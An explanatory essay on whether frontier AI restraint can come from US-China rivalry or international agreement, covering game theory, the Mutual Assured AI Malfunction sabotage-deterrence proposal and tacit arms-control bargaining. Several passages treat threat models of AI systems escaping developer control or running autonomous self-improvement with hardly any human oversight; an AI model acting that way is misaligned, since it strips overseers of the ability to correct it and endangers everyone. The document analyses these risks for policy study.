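# Restraint in Frontier AI Development: Rivalry Among Many Powers or International Agreement

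## What restraint means and two routes to it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Restraint means choosing not to develop, deploy or exploit an AI capability as fast or as far as one could. Calls for restraint rest mainly on two worries. The first is loss of control, meaning that an AI system might act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. The second is that whoever gets far enough ahead might use the lead to dominate everyone else. Both worries grow with the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But a company or government that holds back alone may let a rival take the lead, so the debate is about what could make several rivals hold back at once.

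A developer can exercise restraint by slowing the training of new models, by training at full speed but not releasing the result, or by building and releasing freely but not using the capability against others, for instance in cyberattacks. A mechanism that secures one kind of restraint may do nothing to secure the others. A state that fears retaliation may never attack with AI but still build it as quickly as possible so that it can retaliate itself. A rule on public release still allows a developer to run the unreleased model internally, so it would not reassure anyone worried about loss of control.

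In November 2024, for example, Washington and Beijing agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, cites this in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) as a precedent for cooperation between the two. It is a precedent only for restraint in use, because the agreement put no limit on what either country trains or releases.

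### Rivalry and agreement

Competition can produce restraint without any agreement, as when a government postpones a giant training run because it expects a rival to wreck the data centre if the run goes ahead. Top-down coordination is restraint set by a negotiated agreement or body, with common rules, verification (checking that each party does what it promised) and enforcement. For example, two governments could sign a treaty that caps the size of training runs, provides for inspections of data centres and penalises breaches.

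The case for rivalry usually goes under the name "multipolar". A multipolar world has several holders of comparable power, none able to dominate the rest; a bipolar world has two, a unipolar world one. Under that single name people make at least three different claims:

- Fear of sabotage will stop anyone from making a bid for dominance. This is deterrence, preventing an act by making its author expect a response that costs more than the act gains, and its best-known AI version is the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.
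- Rivals will match each other's concessions by watching each other's conduct, without a written agreement (tacit restraint).
- Many holders of power will check one another, so that none can impose its will.

The claims depend on different conditions. Sabotage requires a target that the rival can find and damage, and matching requires conduct that the rival can observe. Both can work between two parties, and probably work better between two than among ten, since each extra party must be watched and may spoil the arrangement. Only the claim about dispersed power requires many holders, and it concerns restraint in how power is used. It gives little reason to expect restraint on pace, because ten developers of equal strength may well race harder than two.

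"Top-down" covers an equally wide range. The narrowest version is a ban on a single use, like the nuclear understanding of 2024. Miailhe proposes a path that starts with voluntary pledges between companies, adds independent evaluation, and ends in binding rules with an international enforcement body. His model is the protection of the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention of 1985 set only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The broadest version is a single international project that would build the most advanced AI on everyone's behalf. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. The label is misleading because Miailhe uses it for middle powers that pool their money and computing power, which would add a competitor, whereas merging the American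 and Chinese programmes would leave one fewer.

Some coordination fits neither route. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. The researchers had reason to expect fragmentation, but they found that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities without negotiating them. Turbov considers such convergence sturdier than a treaty because it does not collapse when governments change. However, shared priorities such as algorithmic accountability, data protection and workforce adaptation do not slow frontier training runs.

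Much of the AI debate about unipolar and multipolar futures goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. This could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* contrasted a singleton with multipolar outcomes and brought both terms to a wider readership. Bostrom had already set out the core of the dispute in the 2005 paper. A singleton could end dangerous arms races, but if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it, and there would be no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.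 A treaty that caps training runs creates nothing so powerful, so objections to a singleton do not automatically apply to it.

### Why rivals race when they would rather not

Both routes have to deal with the same few obstacles, which the study of war and arms control described long before AI.

One is the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe, the neighbour arms in reply, and both end up worse off though neither meant to attack. Both may prefer mutual safety to superiority, and superiority to weakness, but neither can be sure that the other does. Current arguments about the American lead show how this could happen in AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have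 room to slow down. Anthropic has argued for policies that might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Washington may see such a lead as time to slow down, while Beijing may see a rival that will soon dictate terms. It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington, and no one had a clear answer.

The commitment problem arises because a state's preferences may change after a breakthrough. Beforehand, it may prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and sincerely promise it. Once it holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, it may prefer to exploit that advantage. A rival that foresees this change has little reason to accept even a sincere promise.

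Two simple games model each side's choice between holding back and racing. They differ in how each side ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race while the other holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Race while the other holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Hold back while the other races | Hold back while the other races |

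Only the top two rows differ, but that changes what each side needs in order to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better move whatever the other side does, so both race and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. To escape, they need something that changes the ranking, such as a penalty for racing or the expectation that a rival will retaliate later. In the trust dilemma, a side that is confident the other will hold back will do the same. The obstacle is doubt, so each side needs assurance, meaning credible grounds to believe that nobody will attack or dominate it if it holds back.

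The game that AI competitors are playing depends partly on what they believe about the technology. A competitor may well rank winning alone as the best outcome if it expects to keep control of its AI and gain a decisive advantage from it, but has no reason to if it expects the winner to lose control. The two sides may even be playing different games, with one government seeing a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

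### Three responses to a rival's deployment

The choice is starkest when a government has strong evidence that a rival will soon, say within two years, be able to deploy advanced AI that threatens its interests. The government can accept this, seek an agreement, or coerce the rival.

Acquiescence means letting the rival go ahead. It avoids a conflict, but only the rival then decides how much safety testing is enough and what the system is for. Small states may have no other option. Great powers seldom accept this calmly, though the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had the atomic bomb and could expect to lose that monopoly.

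An agreement before deployment would have to settle when a system is safe enough to use and which uses the other side will tolerate. The uses are probably harder to negotiate. Few governments would object to medical research, but research in fundamental physics might yield an energy source or a weapon. Any such agreement also faces the commitment problem, because the deploying state has to show that it is keeping to the terms.

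Coercion ranges from sanctions through sabotage to military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme faced financial and trade sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked centrifuges, and eventually air strikes. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and each step risks a larger conflict than anyone intended.

The scheme maps only roughly onto the two routes. Agreement is the top-down route, and deterrence relies on the threat of coercion. The scheme has no category for matched concessions, in which a state slows down because its rival has visibly slowed down. Such a state is not acquiescing, has signed no agreement and threatens no one.

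### Who competes

How well any of this fits depends on how many competitors there are and how evenly matched they are. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world "currently bipolar", dominated by the United States and China. But the two are far from equal in computing power, the main physical input to AI. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates maintained by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Segal's older figures of 75% and 15% are from May 2025 and cover the performance of chip clusters.

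The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put all Chinese companies combined at just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and Google alone at about 25%. That count leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Neither is trivial, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, with a wide margin of error. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the United States about 16 times China's computing power, while Epoch AI's shares by destination imply about seven times. Domestic production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in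 2026.

The models themselves are much closer in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months as the recent figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

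The choice of tests explains much of that disagreement. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests deserve more weight.

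Some measures show almost no gap. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that in Stanford's AI Index for 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March, after the two countries had traded the lead several times. This margin cannot be converted into a lag in months. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, as practically level with Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. For general capability, a lag of six to eight months seems the fairest summary. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could grow to as much as nine months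 as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

Copying, or distillation, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and that distillation makes up roughly half of the difference between American and Chinese models. If that is right, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, so a leader that slowed down would also slow the follower somewhat.

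Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, also follow closely behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates that their average lag has been four months since January 2026. This is a problem for restraint in release, because one company may withhold a capability only for another to publish a model with a similar one within a year, and nobody can withdraw open weights once they are published.

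A few companies dominate frontier AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies are small by comparison. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of theirs from such firms. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). An agreement would therefore need the cooperation of fewer parties than the number of AI companies suggests.

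Middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states would like to change this. They hope to gain an edge in some part of the supply chain, or to profit from spreading AI through their economies faster than others. Segal doubts these hopes are realistic if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, chips and capital. Miailhe puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%.

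The present world is therefore bipolar among states rather than strictly multipolar, and one of the two states has far more hardware. Among firms, a few dominate. Whether those firms count as powers of their own depends on the country. Segal writes that the Communist Party is plainly in command in China. In the United States the question is open, as the Pentagon showed when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

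The bipolar arrangement is not secure either. A six-month lag is short as long as each generation of models improves moderately on the last, but if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, as Segal considers possible, the same lag might put the leader out of reach. Matched concessions and fear of sabotage could in principle restrain the two states that lead today, provided that neither pulls far ahead. The argument from dispersed power, however, requires frontier capability to be spread more widely than it has been so far.

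## Holding back for fear of sabotage

The most developed case for restraint through rivalry is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

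The argument starts with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. Both outcomes threaten the watching state's survival, so it doesn't need to work out which is more likely before it acts. Promises would not reassure it either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

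Such a state would choose sabotage over waiting because frontier projects are easy to damage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also judged security at most AI companies in 2025 to be remarkably lax. A government that expects sabotage will conclude that if it bid for dominance, it would probably lose the project and might start a war, so it does not try.

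A gap in capability alarms rivals, and it could widen suddenly if AI systems sped up their own development. The authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja treat starting a recursion as a bid for dominance, which other states could regard as an act of war.

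### Whether the regime already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as both the default condition and a policy to adopt. States already have the means and motive to spy on each other's AI projects and cripple them, so the threat exists without any agreement. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors were more cautious, expecting MAIM to become the default as nations recognized the possibility.

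The cautious version is easier to defend, because a government that has never considered an attack on its data centres will not hold back for fear of one. In *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asked why threats and sabotage beyond export controls were not already visible. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in early 2026, that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking along MAIM's lines. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no moment of decisive defeat approaching. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still listed the lack of a plan for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap in US strategy. The means of sabotage may exist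 by default, but governments do not seem to share the expectation of sabotage that would make it a deterrent.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three premises, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. These probabilities are one analyst's guesses. Because the second premise requires successful attacks, the estimate mostly describes a world in which sabotage happens, though ideally the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter the United States.

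### The escalation ladder and how to steady it

The threatened response escalates in steps. A state would first step up its espionage, then disrupt the project covertly, then mount an open cyberattack, and then physically strike the facilities. Beyond that, it could widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the developer several chances to back down and lets the other side show increasing resolve. Abecassis adds that the saboteur has to try the milder steps to find out whether they work.

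Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect this to stay orderly by itself. They propose several measures to steady it:

- Governments tell each other which AI activities would provoke sabotage, and tie the threat to specific security interests.
- Companies build large data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill few people.
- Both sides refrain from hardening their projects so heavily that the other loses the means to stop them.
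- Both sides accept transparency measures, such as inspections, that help to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs consumer services.

The third measure is the hardest to persuade governments to accept, because it would leave their most valuable industry open to attack. Delaney writes that a government that prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. But if foreign intelligence services can enter a project, they can also steal from it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* elsewhere calls for stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading to terrorists. By contrast, *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States commit to sanctions and other consequences for anyone who steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

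Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The more stable forms come close to being an international agreement with sabotage as the penalty for violations.

### Retaliation and prevention

MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack to prevent something that has not yet happened, and this difference affects every requirement for deterrence.

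| What deterrence needs | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack | A stage in the gradual automation of AI research |
| Warning in time | Minutes, but launches are visible and enough weapons survive to retaliate | Months or years on most projections, possibly days or weeks |
| The ability to respond | Near-certain, devastating retaliation | Sabotage that may only delay the project |
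| A credible threat | A response to an attack | A first attack, which may itself provoke retaliation |
| Safety for the side that complies | A secure arsenal protects a state that waits | A state that stops must rely on its rival stopping too |

Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Under MAD, each superpower could safely wait in a crisis because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, whereas a state that waits too long under MAIM loses the chance to act.

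*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast into a formula. Suppose that a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and then gains the attacker V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and it pays a cost I either way. Waiting costs nothing. The strike is then worth attempting only if V exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 10, D = 100 and an even chance of success, the prize would have to exceed 120. If the chance of success falls to 10%, it would have to exceed 1,000. A secure second strike keeps the chance of success, π, close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough. In an AI race, however, the paper assumes that waiting is not safe, because whoever comes second is dominated in every field and suffers the same ruin as the leader if the leader's system escapes control.

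Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) stable. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, everyone can see it coming, and everyone knows who launched it. The ability to retaliate survives the attack, the retaliation gets through, the weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They find that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks four of these features (an unmistakable trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

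Hendrycks and Khoja object that the list judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Their model is preemption, as in the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not matter whether a retaliatory force survives. They also say MAIM need not last as long as MAD has, only some years, until states can move to something more stable. This answers part of the list, but under MAD it was safe to wait because a retaliatory force would survive a first strike, and the preemption model gives up that protection. Also, unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

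### Red lines and warning time

Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. He doubts that MAIM meets these conditions. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a company that trains a better programming model probably also gets a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what the next model will do, and they often improve a model considerably after training. A country can therefore move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

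Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have drawn a line at a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts also apply words such as "reasonable" without a fixed definition. Delaney adds that Russia does not know precisely which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

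These examples show that a red line can be vague, but they all involve events that everyone would recognise afterwards, such as a blackout or an aircraft over the border. The automation of research involves no such event. If AI systems do half of a company's research this year and most of it next year, a rival may never see a clear point at which to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. If he is right, both a sudden seizure of power and a moment that would clearly justify sabotage are less likely.

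Abecassis also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to learn enough through espionage at the start. That solves the problem for as long as espionage works, though how well anyone can observe a rival's progress is disputed.

Even a clear line is useless if a rival can reach its goal before anyone responds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a country's "breakout time" as the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, and points out that other countries must detect and stop the advance within that time. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis objects that a recursion may be too fast for this, and that a state that waits for one to begin is reacting as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most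 projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that if the projections are wrong, states could use transparency measures to enforce earlier lines.

The first answer relies on forecasts of a process that nobody has observed. It is also hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. If a recursion takes six months, and a rival needs two months to notice it and one to decide what to do, only three months remain for several rounds of pressure, each followed by a pause to see whether the developer backs down. A government that fears a shorter recursion has reason to skip the mild steps, or to begin before the line is crossed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so.

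The second answer is better. Abecassis himself recommends earlier lines, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Such lines are easier to monitor and leave more time. But they would stop much ordinary AI development along with the dangerous kind, and *Superintelligence Strategy* was meant to avoid that.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

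Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. Denial usually carries less risk of escalation. MAIM begins as denial, but he doubts that sabotage can block development well enough, because developers can go back to an earlier version of a model and resume. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them down, but never halted them.

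Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A determined state could also protect its computing power by dispersing it or putting it in defended sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

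Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money that a developer would rather spend on research, so the threat slows a project even if nobody carries it out. A state that hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate also reveals its intentions, which gives its rivals better justification for considering sterner measures. This is a good reply to the claim that MAIM would achieve nothing. A year's delay may let a rival catch up or give safety researchers time. But slowing a state that has decided to race achieves much less than persuading it not to.

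The RAND paper also argues that the threat of sabotage adds little deterrence, because a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it successfully sabotaged. The formula for a nuclear first strike shows how much this weakens deterrence. If a bid for superintelligence has a 10% chance of success and a cost of 10, and failure brings no further harm, then D is zero and the prize has to exceed only 100, compared with 1,000 for the nuclear attacker. To raise the threshold, the saboteur has to threaten harm beyond the loss of the project, which is deterrence by punishment rather than by denial.

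Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would press on if it expected a robust response. They may be right about a cautious government. Abecassis accepts that leaders often dislike gambling, and that a high chance of losing a vast investment might deter them even when the expected gain is positive. But MAIM's proponents describe the prize as permanent dominance and the penalty for losing as subjugation. A leader who believes that has reason to accept very poor odds.

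### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state planning sabotage has to consider how its victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might forgo sabotage because it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation in advance.

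Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change as governments grasp what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. But a government may accept this justification and still be afraid to act on it. They also cite the American power grid as proof that vague threats work, since no rival has brought it down by cyberattack. But if fear of retaliation protects the grid, it may also protect data centres from sabotage.

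China's willingness to take the risk also depends on how it sees the alternative. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. An attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and a defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from networks and vary how it delivers its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could fall far behind in AI without facing conquest, so it would have much less reason to start a war. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible.

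MAIM works only if governments take superintelligence seriously, but taking it seriously also makes preventive war more tempting. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for policy advisers, who can either explain how powerful the technology may become or say little and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* at the low end. If the low estimates are right, war over AI is less likely, but so is the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

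### What the complying side gets

Deterrence also requires that states be safe if they comply, because a state that expects to be harmed whatever it does has no reason to comply. None of the seven conditions Abecassis lists covers this, although he mentions assurances as a subject for further work.

Under MAIM, a state is expected to give up its bid for dominance even though its rival might continue in secret. A promise not to exploit the resulting power would run into the commitment problem. Patell and Guest add that a penalty that restrains a government today may look trivial once it has overwhelming power, and that new people may be in office by then. They think uncertainty makes the problem easier, because a rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible needs less reassurance to decide against war.

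Hendrycks and Khoja reject trust as a basis for restraint. In their scheme, a state that complies is safe because it can still sabotage its rival's project if the rival resumes. This reasoning holds as long as both sides stay equally vulnerable to sabotage, but the United States has several times China's computing power and could disperse or defend more of it. The scheme also protects a state only from projects that cross the line that would trigger sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that even if mutual threats settled the contest between states, the world would still be exposed to AI systems that do not share human aims.

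Mazarr would replace the threats with mutual pledges not to attack and with defences that make an attack pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience. Their strategy explicitly does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress, so it might prevent a war without restraining development.

### A third and fourth rival

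Most of this debate assumes two states, each with an AI project that the other can damage, but Russia does not fit that assumption. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war once it loses hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Because such a state has little AI of its own to lose, it can threaten its rivals' projects without facing the same threat, and nothing in MAIM itself restrains it from sabotage.

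Additional rivals also make sabotage harder to attribute. If an American training run fails, the cause might be China, Russia, a disloyal employee or an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage will hold back whoever the saboteur is. That is true of the decision to start a project, but they also want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings that the developer has crossed a line. A developer that cannot identify the attacker does not know which line it crossed or with whom to negotiate. Mueller notes that covert attacks weaken any deterrence that depends on punishment. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American project and leave China to take the blame.

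Mistakes also become more likely as the number of states grows. Two states watching each other make two assessments, while four make twelve, because each watches three others. If every assessment had an independent 5% chance of producing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10% with two states and 46% with four. Precautions also become easier to misread. If the United States protected its data centres against Russia, China might conclude that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance.

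Having more potential saboteurs can make sabotage less certain, because each would prefer that another took the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each threatened state gains twice as much from stopping a dangerous project as it loses by carrying out the sabotage. A single threatened state will act. If there are two, and neither knows what the other will do, each acts half the time in the model's symmetric solution. There is then a 25% chance that neither acts and a 25% chance that both attack at once, which the victim could easily mistake for a joint assault. With three threatened states, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 35%.

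## Holding back when a rival does the same, without a treaty

A government that fears a rival's AI project can slow its own project a little, where the rival can see it, and wait to find out whether the rival slows down too. If the rival doesn't, the government speeds up again. Unlike sabotage, this offers the rival something in return for holding back.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated such exchanges between adversaries as part of the same subject as open haggling. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a Cold War paper that went online in 2011, George Downs and David Rocke later defined tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to influence another state's policy through its actions rather than through diplomatic exchanges. They call this bargaining rather than coercion because the result depends on some voluntary behaviour by both sides. A country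 at war that avoids bombing civilian targets in the hope that its enemy will do the same is bargaining tacitly, even if the two governments are also talking.

### One concession at a time

Downs and Rocke quote a specific plan for reciprocal restraint that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1985. The United States would build 400 small single-warhead missiles and temporarily halve the rest of its nuclear forces. It would send half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, mothball half its bombers, and bury half its Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks. The cut would become permanent if the Soviet Union agreed and followed through, and otherwise the United States could dig out the silos and recall the submarines.

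Moscow could have seen such a cut, and Washington could have reversed it and would have had enough weapons left to stay safe in the meantime. An AI concession is harder to design. A government might have its companies leave a finished data centre idle for three months and invite its rival to do the same. It could switch the centre on at any time, but it could not recover the lost time. For a leader only six to eight months ahead, three months is a large part of the lead.

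The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a longer sequence in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under his Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), one side announces a series of small unilateral steps, carries them out and invites the other side to reciprocate. If the other side does, the first takes larger steps. Sarah Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that Presidents Kennedy and George H. W. Bush both used the approach to move arms control forward. She notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded his conditions for success to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

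Interest in parallel restraint revived in the 1980s because formal negotiations were achieving little, according to a project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants. Kenneth Adelman, who then ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a Foreign Affairs article, *Arms Control with and without Agreements*, that such restraint could achieve some of what treaties were failing to deliver.

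### Why a rival would keep matching

Repetition can make restraint pay even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that races today may face a racing rival tomorrow. The simplest way to exploit this is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates on the first move and afterwards copies the other's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, gives the exact condition under which a player facing tit for tat can do no better than play it too. Call the payoff for racing against a restrained rival T, for mutual restraint R, for mutual racing P and for being the only one to hold back S. If w is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one, the condition is

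w ≥ max((T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S))

With the usual textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, w must be at least two-thirds.

Restraint is easier to sustain when rounds are short. Axelrod treats a round as the time a player needs to notice a change in the other's conduct and respond, which in an arms race might be a yearly budget cycle. Suppose the future loses 3% of its weight each month, through impatience or the chance that the contest ends. If rivals can respond within a month, the next round's weight, w, is 0.97 and restraint is easy to sustain. If they need a year, w falls to 0.69, which is barely enough. If they need 18 months, w is 0.58, and a side gains by racing even knowing that its rival will eventually respond.

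### When restraint looks like cheating

Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race to find out how much a state can gain by moving first. Each side begins at the rate of build-up that suits it best individually. State A then tries one of seven strategies without knowing how State B will react. B may reciprocate by copying A's last change, reciprocate cautiously by answering a concession with a smaller one, or continue its own build-up regardless, which Downs and Rocke call Deadlock. If both had been adding ten missiles a turn and A now adds only four, a reciprocating B also adds four, a cautious B adds seven, and a B playing Deadlock adds ten. A's best strategy depends on how likely A thinks each reaction is.

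The simulation also gave states a biased view of each other. Downs and Rocke report that a larger bias than the one they used makes tacit bargaining "almost impossible", while anything smaller would be "historically naive". Tacit bargaining could therefore work in their model only at about the lowest level of bias they considered realistic.

Bias does so much damage because it compounds with each reply. Suppose two states have cut back to adding four missiles a turn, but each overestimates the other's additions by 10% and matches its estimate. After ten replies, they are again adding more than ten a turn, and each believes it has only matched the other.

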